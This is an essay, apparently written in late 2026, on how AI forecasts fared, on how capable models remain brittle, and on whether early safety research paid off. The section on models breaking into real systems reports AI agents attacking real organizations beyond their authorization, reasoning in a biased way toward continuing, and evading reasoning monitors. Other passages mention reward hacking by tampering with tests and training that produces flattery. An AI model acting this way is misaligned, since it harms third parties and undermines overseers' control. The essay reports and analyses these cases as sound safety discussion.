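The 2026 panel of the One Hundred Year Study on AI, an academic review that appears every five years, concluded that few people had predicted, even five years earlier, where AI would be (Smith, 2026, *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream*). Practitioners also failed to predict this, but they were usually less wrong than people further from the work. They judged the overall pace from 2016 to 2022 well, and in 2025 their forecasts were closer than the public's and, for a while, closer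 than those of the best general forecasters. A reader in 2015 therefore had some reason to prefer a researcher's guess about the next few years to a physicist's or a carmaker's. But researchers' forecasts of human-level AI varied by decades depending on how the question was worded, and the few researchers whom reporters quoted were more doubtful than most of their colleagues.

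## Did AI systems stop being brittle as they became more capable?

AI became very capable while remaining brittle, which the skeptics of 2015 had mostly assumed was impossible. By December 2026 AI had proved some of the most famous conjectures in mathematics, yet the best models still sometimes miscounted the coffee mugs in a picture. These models are much less narrow than the systems of 2015, and they fail less often at most things.

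### Famous problems in mathematics

Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, consists of research-level problems. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to measure further progress, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 量子位. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 98%.

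The people who wrote those problems already had the answers, but nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with the company's model, Claude. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks and steered the search towards certain ideas, but acknowledged that Claude far surpassed him in the final stages.

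Five years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had been delighted when a model scored 55% on a school arithmetic test. Children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*.

These results show that brittle systems can achieve a great deal, but they are weaker evidence that AI has become reliable. The Riemann proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Claude makes mistakes, as all language models do, but Lean rejects any step that does not follow. A model can therefore make thousands of mistakes along the way and still produce a correct proof.

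A capable model can still fail on most of the problems it tries, as OpenAI's results of October 2026 show. Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company asked an unreleased model to try about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts, organized into 372 families. Even if every manuscript had solved a different problem, the model would have failed on more than four out of five. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the manuscripts, all from a group that had no Lean proofs.

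A more controlled test produced very few successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five models on 68 open problems chosen from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. They point out that announced solutions don't give a success rate, because companies seldom say how many problems their models failed to solve.

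With a dependable checker, a low success rate is less of a handicap than it sounds. Suppose a model has a 3% chance of solving a certain problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance of at least one success in 100 tries is

1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 95%

The model won't solve some problems no matter how often it tries, so real results will be worse than calculated. But the calculation explains how a system that usually fails can still make discoveries, as long as someone or something can recognize a success.

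### Why many of the old failures disappeared

In 2015 engineers usually trained a network for one task, using examples that people had labelled. A large language model starts with a much broader task, predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer. Predicting the next word of a translation takes some knowledge of both languages, and predicting the last line of a worked sum takes some arithmetic, so a network picks up many skills as it gets better at prediction.

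This largely removed the limit on labelled data that Ng had described in 2016. It also weakened his argument from translation. A language model can learn most of its Chinese from Chinese text alone, and it needs translated text mainly to connect Chinese to another language.

Companies then train the model further by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method behind DeepMind's Atari player. The model tries a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kind of reasoning that led to correct ones. The Atari player had failed at Montezuma's Revenge because it had no early successes to learn from. A model already trained on a vast amount of text gets some answers right from the start, so it does have successes to learn from. Mathematics suits this method particularly well, as Mint notes, because an answer is either right or wrong.

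AI systems have improved most clearly at learning from little experience, one of the Atari player's worst weaknesses. ARC-AGI-3, a recent test, measures how efficiently a model learns unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and took about half as many actions per level as people did, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The model got that score when OpenAI's own software connected it to the games. With the test's standard software, the score dropped to 62.7%. The custom software may have supplied tools that the standard version lacks, so the difference may not all be due to brittleness, but the model's performance depended on more than the puzzles. The foundation that runs the test also warned that closed puzzles with fixed rules do not capture the complexity of the real world.

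Researchers did not need a separate invention for each of the old failures. In 2023 models were notorious for miscounting the letter r in "strawberry", and people inside the laboratories could already see that the next generation would get it right. Someone who had collected such mistakes as evidence of a permanent limit would have had to replace the collection every year or two. (Companies can also train a model on the very examples that people make fun of, so one repaired example doesn't prove that the underlying weakness is gone.)

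### Mistakes on easy questions

Some weaknesses have lasted. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models *Humanity’s First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. The questions come in groups of four close variants. One shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

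On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues then counted a group of question variants as passed only if a model was consistently right across the variants and across repeated tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet when one success in several tries was enough, all five passed every group. So they had the ability each group required but did not use it every time. Other models were much less consistent, and the worst of the 18 had a gap of 80 percentage points between its best and its dependable performance.

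The exam exaggerates how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if it produced at least one wrong answer when they put it four times to five models in May and June 2026. They also kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The results are good evidence that absurd failures still happen, but they don't measure how common such failures are in everyday use.

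Pictures caused 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text, which suggests that the errors often come from misreading the image rather than from reasoning badly about it.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of how models perceive pictures, found failures that persisted over repeated tries. Even when one correct answer in three tries was enough, models passed only 16.0% of the counting questions on average, and the best model passed 27.5%. Before the researchers added GPT-6 Astra to the comparison, all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 questions on every try. GPT-6 Astra did worse than a Chinese model, Qwen-3.8-Max, at perceiving colour, although it was a better model overall.

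Adversarial examples, the oldest of these weaknesses, also still fool networks. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) examined them using CIFAR-10, the same small photographs on which Goodfellow and colleagues had fooled a network 87% of the time in 2014. By 2024 the best networks classified nearly all normal pictures correctly, but the most robust network the team could train was right only about 74% of the time under attack. (The two studies altered the pictures by different amounts, so the figures are not strictly comparable.) The team predicted that larger networks and more data would slowly raise accuracy under attack to about 90% and no further. It estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks change a picture so much that the original label no longer fits.

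A system can be superhuman at its task and still be brittle, though in 2015 one could imagine that brittleness would disappear once a system became good enough. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays Go better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders that a good human player would avoid, rather than by playing well. People then learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

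### How small errors add up

A model that is right 99% of the time seems reliable, and for a single question it is. But companies now use models as agents that carry out long series of actions, and a mistake at any point may ruin the result. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of completing n steps = pⁿ

With p at 0.99 and 100 steps, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

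| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Mathematical proofs needed only one success, but here the model has to succeed every time. A model with the same underlying error rate can therefore look brilliant at proofs and useless in this situation.

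The table also shows why progress can seem sudden. An agent that is 99% reliable on each step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps, while raising its reliability to 99.9% extends that to about 690. Few users would notice an improvement of less than one percentage point in conversation, but it lets the agent finish jobs ten times as long.

Real agents don't fit the formula exactly, because many mistakes don't cause the whole task to fail. If an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine out of ten, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Recovering from mistakes may therefore matter as much as avoiding them. Errors also tend to cluster on the hard parts of a job, so an agent may complete one long task easily and fail at another every time.

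Agents still fail at a large share of long jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work, on tasks that took it roughly 40 minutes each, by OpenAI's figures. Its predecessor scored 65.7%. Kapoor and Narayanan, critics of claims about human-level AI, helped write a paper that proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy. They think reliability has lagged behind, according to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026).

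### The skeptics' case in 2026

The skeptics with the best current case accept that AI has become very capable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as proofs, and open-ended tasks, such as deciding what is worth investigating and making a convincing case for the answer.

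Kapoor and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment in which AI agents did open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it. Expert reviewers decisively rejected the papers. This first result appeared in July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and the team plans to repeat the experiment regularly with better models. Their plan is an improvement on the skepticism of 2015, when few of the interviewed researchers named a test that could soon prove them wrong.

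There is also good reason to expect such a gap, because reinforcement learning needs some way to tell a good attempt from a bad one, and no program can reliably judge whether a research question was interesting. But it is hard to say how long the gap will last. According to Mint, people used to think mathematics would be one of the last fields that AI transformed. Researchers may find ways to check more kinds of work, or skills that a model learns on checkable tasks may carry over to other tasks. The gap is a weakness of AI in 2026, and a forecaster who assumes it will persist needs an argument, just as Ng needed one in 2015.

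Kapoor and colleagues also argue that even after a system becomes capable, people and organizations change slowly, and that this will limit the pace of AI's effects more than the technology will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless someone reforms them.

Unreliability is one cause of this delay. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Much like the agents that played Pong, it had learned a shortcut. One sign it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is little help to a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

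Even a much better system may save less work than people would expect from its accuracy. If one answer in fifty is wrong and nobody can tell which, a careful employer needs someone to check all fifty. So AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis while many offices still find little use for it.

This position is much more defensible than the claim that human-level AI is centuries away, but it is a different claim, about how fast AI will change society. It would hold even if human-level AI arrived soon. Kapoor and colleagues also don't use it to dismiss the risks of AI. They want several kinds of defense against those risks, and they think the most neglected is society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

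### Whether unreliable AI is less dangerous

Brittleness might still be reassuring, because the takeover that Bostrom feared would probably require a long plan against opponents who could interfere at any time. A system with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step would fail at a 100-step plan almost two-thirds of the time. The need for secrecy would make the plan harder still, because one visible mistake could expose it. Brittleness was therefore a sound reason to think that the systems of 2015 could not carry out a takeover.

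Unreliability is a weaker reason for skepticism about AI risk once a system can try more than once. If ten copies each independently had a 37% chance of completing a plan, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 99%. The first failure might alert people, but only if they noticed it, and they would still have to react in time. If unreliability is what keeps a dangerous system in check, every improvement in reliability also removes some of that protection, and companies are working hard on such improvements because customers want them.

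A catastrophe also does not have to come from a long plan. In October 2015, Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Eric Horvitz, a former president, published *Rise of Concerns about AI* in *Communications of the ACM*. Horvitz had recently told Fortune that people would not lose control of AI. They did not treat superintelligence as an urgent danger in the article either, but they urged researchers to work on nearer dangers, including programming errors, cyberattacks and systems that take instructions too literally. For example, a self-driving car told to get to the airport as quickly as possible might ignore the speed limit.

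Dietterich and Horvitz knew about the same weaknesses as the researchers in Sofge's article and considered those weaknesses dangerous. An error that is harmless when a program labels photographs can kill someone when the program drives a car.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain or OpenAI, turned this idea into a research programme. It dealt with accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. One of its five problems was how a system behaves when conditions differ from its training. For example, a robot that has learned to clean offices might use methods that are dangerous on a factory floor. The worst case is a system that fails with high confidence, as image networks did when they mislabelled altered digits. A system that can detect unfamiliar conditions can stop and ask for help.

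Better systems do not automatically reduce the harm from accidents, because people give them more to do. If a new model makes a tenth as many serious mistakes per task but people trust it with a hundred times as many tasks, the number of serious mistakes rises tenfold.

### Models that broke into real systems

By 2026 such accidents had happened. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organizations' computer systems. The company had been testing the models' skill at cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured it and the models were online. Each run involved between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. Whatever their error rate, the models kept pursuing a goal for hours and found new approaches when earlier ones failed.

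In July Anthropic said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they mistook them for part of the simulation, which looked like a simple case of brittleness. By September it had concluded instead that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, which it called biased reasoning, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task, which it called recklessness.

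The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded harmful software to a public library that programmers around the world use. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, although it had clear evidence that they were not. Anthropic then showed the same evidence, piece by piece, to separate copies of the model that had not been working on the task, and they were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. So the model could interpret the evidence correctly but failed to do so during the task. This resembles the gap that Kelly and colleagues measured with coffee mugs, except that here the error consistently favored finishing the task.

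Anthropic also reran the case from various points with stronger hints that the environment was real. Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but did not act very differently, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. If it had merely been mistaken about its situation, better information should have changed its behavior more.

In another incident, an unreleased research model tested whether its surroundings were real, reached the wrong conclusion, and later realized its mistake and stopped its attack. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the same run, it usually continued, so the company thinks the good outcome may have been luck. A model's good behavior can be as unreliable as its arithmetic, so one run in which it does the right thing is weak evidence of what it will do in the next.

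A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was a real company. It assumed it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. This comes closest to an honest misunderstanding, and the model attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that it had no permission.

The models had been instructed to carry out an attack, they kept to the exercise they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done, so none of this amounts to an AI takeover. Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But it can occur without a faulty set-up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions in a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

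Anthropic tested monitors, AI systems that read a model's reasoning and look for dangerous behavior, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The monitors concluded from the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and that no one was being harmed. Other safeguards, which Anthropic uses in its products, would have blocked the attack.

Newer models behave better in tests. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two later Claude models did so about 30% of the time. OpenAI, whose agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, tested whether models go beyond their authorized target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none.

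Zero failures in testing is encouraging, but it can't rule out rare failures. As a rule of thumb, if a model behaves well in all of n trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so 100 clean trials are compatible with a rate of 3%. The trials also have to resemble the situations the model will meet. Before the incidents, Anthropic had tested its models for dangerous behavior and found no warning of anything this serious, but it had never given them an exercise that both contained mixed signals about whether the surroundings were real and had no solution within the permitted limits.

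## Did a distant date justify putting off work on AI risk?

Even if Ng, LeCun and the others were right in 2015 that human-level AI was decades away, that would not settle whether work on its dangers could wait. Ng thought it could. He compared the danger with overpopulation on Mars and told Splinter that it was "just not productive to work on that right now". People have since done enough research on these dangers to test his claim.

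### The case for waiting

The best support for Ng's claim is that nobody in 2015 knew what human-level AI would look like. For the same reason, Bengio had found it hard to see how anyone could design safeguards in advance. Someone trying to make AI safe in 1985, for example, would probably have studied expert systems, and ways of checking hand-written rules would have been little use for neural networks.

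Researchers who wait also get better tools and real systems to experiment on. In the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), even Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI and wanted the work to start at once, conceded that the technical problems might look less daunting after a few more decades of AI research.

In 1994, Etzioni and Daniel Weld published a paper on how a program could avoid doing harm while carrying out its instructions. But Etzioni told Khatchadourian that he had come to see the larger problem as too remote to think about productively.

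### What became of the early research

In March 2015 Stuart Russell was working on how a machine could learn what people value. He described one method, inverse reinforcement learning, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). The machine observes behavior and tries to work out the score that the behavior is meant to raise, which is the reverse of what DeepMind's Atari player did. A household robot might see its owner grind coffee beans every morning and infer that coffee matters to people. Ng and Russell had published one of the first papers on the method in 2000.

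A close relative of this method became standard. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a program's behavior and asked which they preferred. A network learned to give each clip a score r, so that

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If clip A scores 2 points more than clip B, the network predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. The program then used reinforcement learning to learn to earn high scores. After about 900 comparisons, a simulated robot could do a backflip, a task that is very hard to write a scoring rule for by hand. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same method to written answers, first to make GPT-3 follow instructions and then to build ChatGPT.

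So a safety method that researchers developed on games and simulated robots also worked on language models, which few people in 2016 expected to become the leading AI systems. But it succeeded only partly. The method teaches a model to produce what people approve of, which can include flattery and convincing mistakes, and such training did not prevent the break-ins of 2026.

Some early work held up better in the problems it listed than in the solutions it proposed. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned of "reward hacking", in which a program earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. Its examples included a cleaning robot that closes its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. Years later, models that wrote software learned to pass tests by tampering with them.

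Research into how networks work internally also carried over to language models, though the methods had to change. In 2015 Chris Olah and others at Google generated pictures that strongly activated particular parts of an image network, to find out what those parts detected. The technique relies on changing pixels by tiny amounts, which is impossible with words. Olah later led similar research on language models at Anthropic.

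MIRI's work from these years has had much less influence on how companies build AI. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) noted that it relied more on formal logic and philosophy than most machine-learning research did. In 2016 MIRI published a procedure for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that no one has yet proved or refuted. Theorists admired it, but it is far too slow for practical use. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research because it no longer expected such research to succeed in time.

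Russell's group at Berkeley produced a result in 2016 that shows exactly how a method can fail to fit. The group asked when a machine would let a person switch it off. Suppose a machine thinks that a planned action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. It can act at once, or wait and let the owner switch it off if the action is bad:

value of acting at once = 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

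value of leaving the choice to the owner = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A machine that is unsure what its owner wants therefore has a reason to leave the switch alone. But the result assumes that the machine calculates values explicitly and that its owner judges correctly. Engineers do not write a language model's goals. Any goals it has emerge from training, so nobody can simply install the right kind of uncertainty, which is the difficulty Bengio had in mind.

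These well-known examples aren't a full count, so they can't establish a success rate for early safety research, but they suggest that experiments on learning systems carried over better than theories about an idealized future machine. Ng was right that much of the work might not fit, but wrong that none of it could be productive.

OpenAI would plausibly have invented the comparison method soon anyway, once it had a product that needed it, because the method makes a chatbot more useful. A defender of waiting could cite this, but companies have less reason to hurry with research that only reduces a danger.

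### Warning time and research time

LeCun wrote on Facebook that any danger was at least a few decades away. In *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, Muehlhauser (2016) answered that this was probably right and that he and Bostrom had been saying so all along, though LeCun had phrased it as a disagreement. Muehlhauser had explained in his article for the World Economic Forum that both of them expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They still wanted to start work on safety because they thought it would take several decades of research and coordination, as with climate change. Bostrom even suspected that making AI safe would take longer than building it.

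On this view, a date for human-level AI settles nothing until someone also estimates how long the protective work will take:

latest safe starting date = date of arrival − years of work needed

The skeptics said a great deal about when human-level AI would arrive and almost nothing about how long work on its risks would take. If human-level AI arrives in 2060, work that takes 40 years has to start by 2020, while work that takes five years can wait until 2055.

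Since nobody knows the date of arrival, a person who waits is really planning to start when the signs become clear. That plan is safe only if the warning time, from clear signs to arrival, is at least as long as the research takes. Suppose that human-level AI has a 10% chance of arriving within 25 years, and that in half of those cases the warning comes too late. Then

chance that waiting leaves too little time = 0.10 × 0.5 = 5%

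In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, the median researcher asked about tasks gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within only 15 years, so the 10% is not alarmist. The half is a guess, and the skeptics could have disputed it. Jeff Hawkins came closest to disputing it when he said that people could easily change direction if a threat appeared, which assumes that the warning would be long or the work quick.

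Starting at once would remove only part of the 5%. If human-level AI came in five years and the research took twenty, even research started at once would finish too late. If starting at once worked in one in five of the cases where waiting fails, it would lower the chance of disaster by at most one percentage point. That is still a large reduction when everyone alive is at risk.

Russell preferred to make the point with a story. In 2014 he, Hawking and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek asked readers of The Independent to imagine a message from a superior alien civilization saying it would arrive in a few decades. They wrote in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that we would probably not reply "OK, call us when you get here", but that people were treating AI more or less this way. In Russell's 2019 book, as Time recounts, the aliens say they will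 come in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

The story shows that a distant date is no reason for indifference. But its aliens are certain to come and have announced when, which makes preparation look more urgent than the facts about AI alone would. The story also doesn't settle whether anyone could do anything useful in the first year, which was Ng's point. However, AI researchers can study each version of the systems they build, while the people in the story could learn nothing about the aliens by experiment.

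Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars has the opposite bias, because a planet fills up slowly and anyone could count the inhabitants, which would leave time to respond. The two comparisons differ mainly in how much warning they assume, and neither is evidence of how much warning we will have with AI.

### Small chances of disaster

AI researchers had discussed the matter among themselves before Bostrom's book made it famous. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), gathered a group at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the hazards of genetic research. Most of the group doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Bart Selman, who helped organize the panel, described the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic—it's not going to happen".

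David McAllester, who led the discussion of long-term consequences, was less comfortable. He told Khatchadourian that claiming to be 99% certain of fifty safe years felt like hubris. Someone can agree with him and still expect fifty safe years, but even a 1% chance of catastrophe is far more than engineers accept in a bridge or an aircraft.

The group concluded that nobody could evaluate the dangers without more technical work, but also that researchers should focus on nearer concerns. These conclusions are hard to reconcile. If people put off the work needed to judge a danger because the danger seems remote, they will keep relying on an unchecked impression.

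Physicists had faced a similar choice in early 1939. Leo Szilard had just heard that uranium atoms split, and he wanted colleagues to keep quiet about a possible chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Isidor Rabi asked him to explain, he put the chance of a chain reaction at about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means they might die of it.

Szilard later wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it. Bengio quotes the passage and credits the political scientist Allan Dafoe with observing that caution means different things in science and in decision-making. A scientist who announces something with a 10% chance of being true will usually embarrass himself, while someone who ignores a 10% chance of disaster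 will usually be fine but may not survive if it happens. LeCun and Ng were cautious in Fermi's sense when they warned against hype, but that kind of caution is no guide to whether to prepare.

The episode also shows how short a warning can be. Szilard had believed for five years that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, but on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. He learned of fission within weeks, and less than seven years later the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan.

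Szilard's precautions had mixed results. He borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium and confirmed in one afternoon that splitting uranium releases the neutrons a chain reaction requires. He tried to keep this secret, but a French team published the same discovery and Fermi then insisted on publishing too. Szilard also warned of a German bomb in a letter that Einstein signed, and the letter helped start the American bomb programme.

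### Etzioni's poll and the reply

In September 2016 Etzioni published a poll of experts in response to Bostrom. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, AAAI had sent an anonymous question that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honors for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

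| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni called anything more than 25 years away "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and took the poll results to show that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, so Etzioni had in effect counted one of the best-known researchers worried about AI as unconcerned. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore catastrophic climate change. They also quoted Bostrom's statement that his argument did not assume a breakthrough was near.

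They pointed out that Etzioni had not asked about danger. Bostrom's own poll had, and more than half of the most-cited researchers who answered said there was at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. But "bad" covers much more than extinction, and the average probability these researchers gave to an existential catastrophe was 8%, according to Muehlhauser's article.

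The poll's categories don't show how likely each fellow thought superintelligence was within 25 years, which matters most for the decision. A fellow who put that chance at 10% would still have ticked "more than 25 years", so most of the answers are compatible with the 5% risk in the example above. Only "never" would justify ignoring the problem, and 20 fellows gave that answer. The other three-quarters of respondents expected superintelligence to arrive eventually.

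Etzioni responded in November. He apologized for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still wanted people to judge claims about AI risk by data, but he did not defend the idea that a danger stops mattering if it is more than 25 years away.

### What early work cost

In 2015 very little money went into research on AI risk. The charity evaluator GiveWell reported that MIRI and Bostrom's institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, on top of Musk's $10 million. Even if a catastrophe cost no more than one year of the world's economic output, then about $75 trillion, spending $12 million to lower its chance by one in six million would be worthwhile.

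That calculation is too permissive, because it justifies almost any precaution when the possible loss is large enough. The money and the researchers' time also had other uses. Ng worried that fear of distant dangers would distract governments from job losses, while Bostrom worried that nearer problems such as privacy and driverless cars would crowd out long-term ones.

Ng had a good reason not to work on AI risk himself, since he had no ideas for it and was unusually good at something else, but that isn't a reason for nobody to work on it. A field with thousands of researchers could spare a few dozen, and by the end of March 2015 about 300 research groups had applied for Musk's money, according to Quanta Magazine. Some surely applied because money was available, but they still had projects to propose.

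Concern about AI risk may also have brought the danger closer. Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, partly because he feared what Google might do with advanced AI, and OpenAI then did as much as any company to speed up the field. The comparison method also helped turn language models into popular products. Szilard's letter had a similar effect on nuclear weapons. This is a better objection to early action than Ng's, but it applies much less to studying how systems fail than to founding laboratories and starting races.

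### Which skeptics signed the open letter

By January 2015 many researchers had publicly said that useful work on AI risk could already be done. Russell drafted an open letter after a conference in Puerto Rico, and over 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, gives no date for human-level AI. It calls research on making AI "robust and beneficial" important and timely, and says there are "concrete research directions that can be pursued today". An attached document listed examples. The institute later offered to fund research on topics including how to prove that a system meets its specification, how to prevent unwanted behavior in a system that does, and how people can keep control of a system once it is running.

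More than 8,000 people eventually signed the letter. The institute's list of prominent signers includes LeCun, Bengio, Etzioni, Dileep George, Hinton and Horvitz, but not Ng or Feigenbaum. Selman, who had described the dismissive mood at Asilomar, also signed. So most of the researchers whom reporters quoted to calm the public had also endorsed research on making AI safe. They could sign without changing their minds about timing, because they only had to agree that the research was worth doing now.

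Their signatures are weaker evidence that they worried about loss of control. The letter never mentions superintelligence or extinction, and a researcher could have signed it with self-driving cars in mind. GiveWell could not tell how many signers meant to support work on controlling advanced AI. It argued that there was reason for concern either way, because either experts took the danger seriously or people who should have been examining it had failed to do so. The second half of this argument is unconvincing, because a researcher might have examined the danger, dismissed it and still signed the letter to support work on safer cars.

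Bengio wrote in 2023 that he had thought it good that some people studied AI safety, and had been content to carry on with his own research. This position was probably common among the signers. When he finally read more of the safety research that year, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. By then he thought human-level AI might be only five years away.
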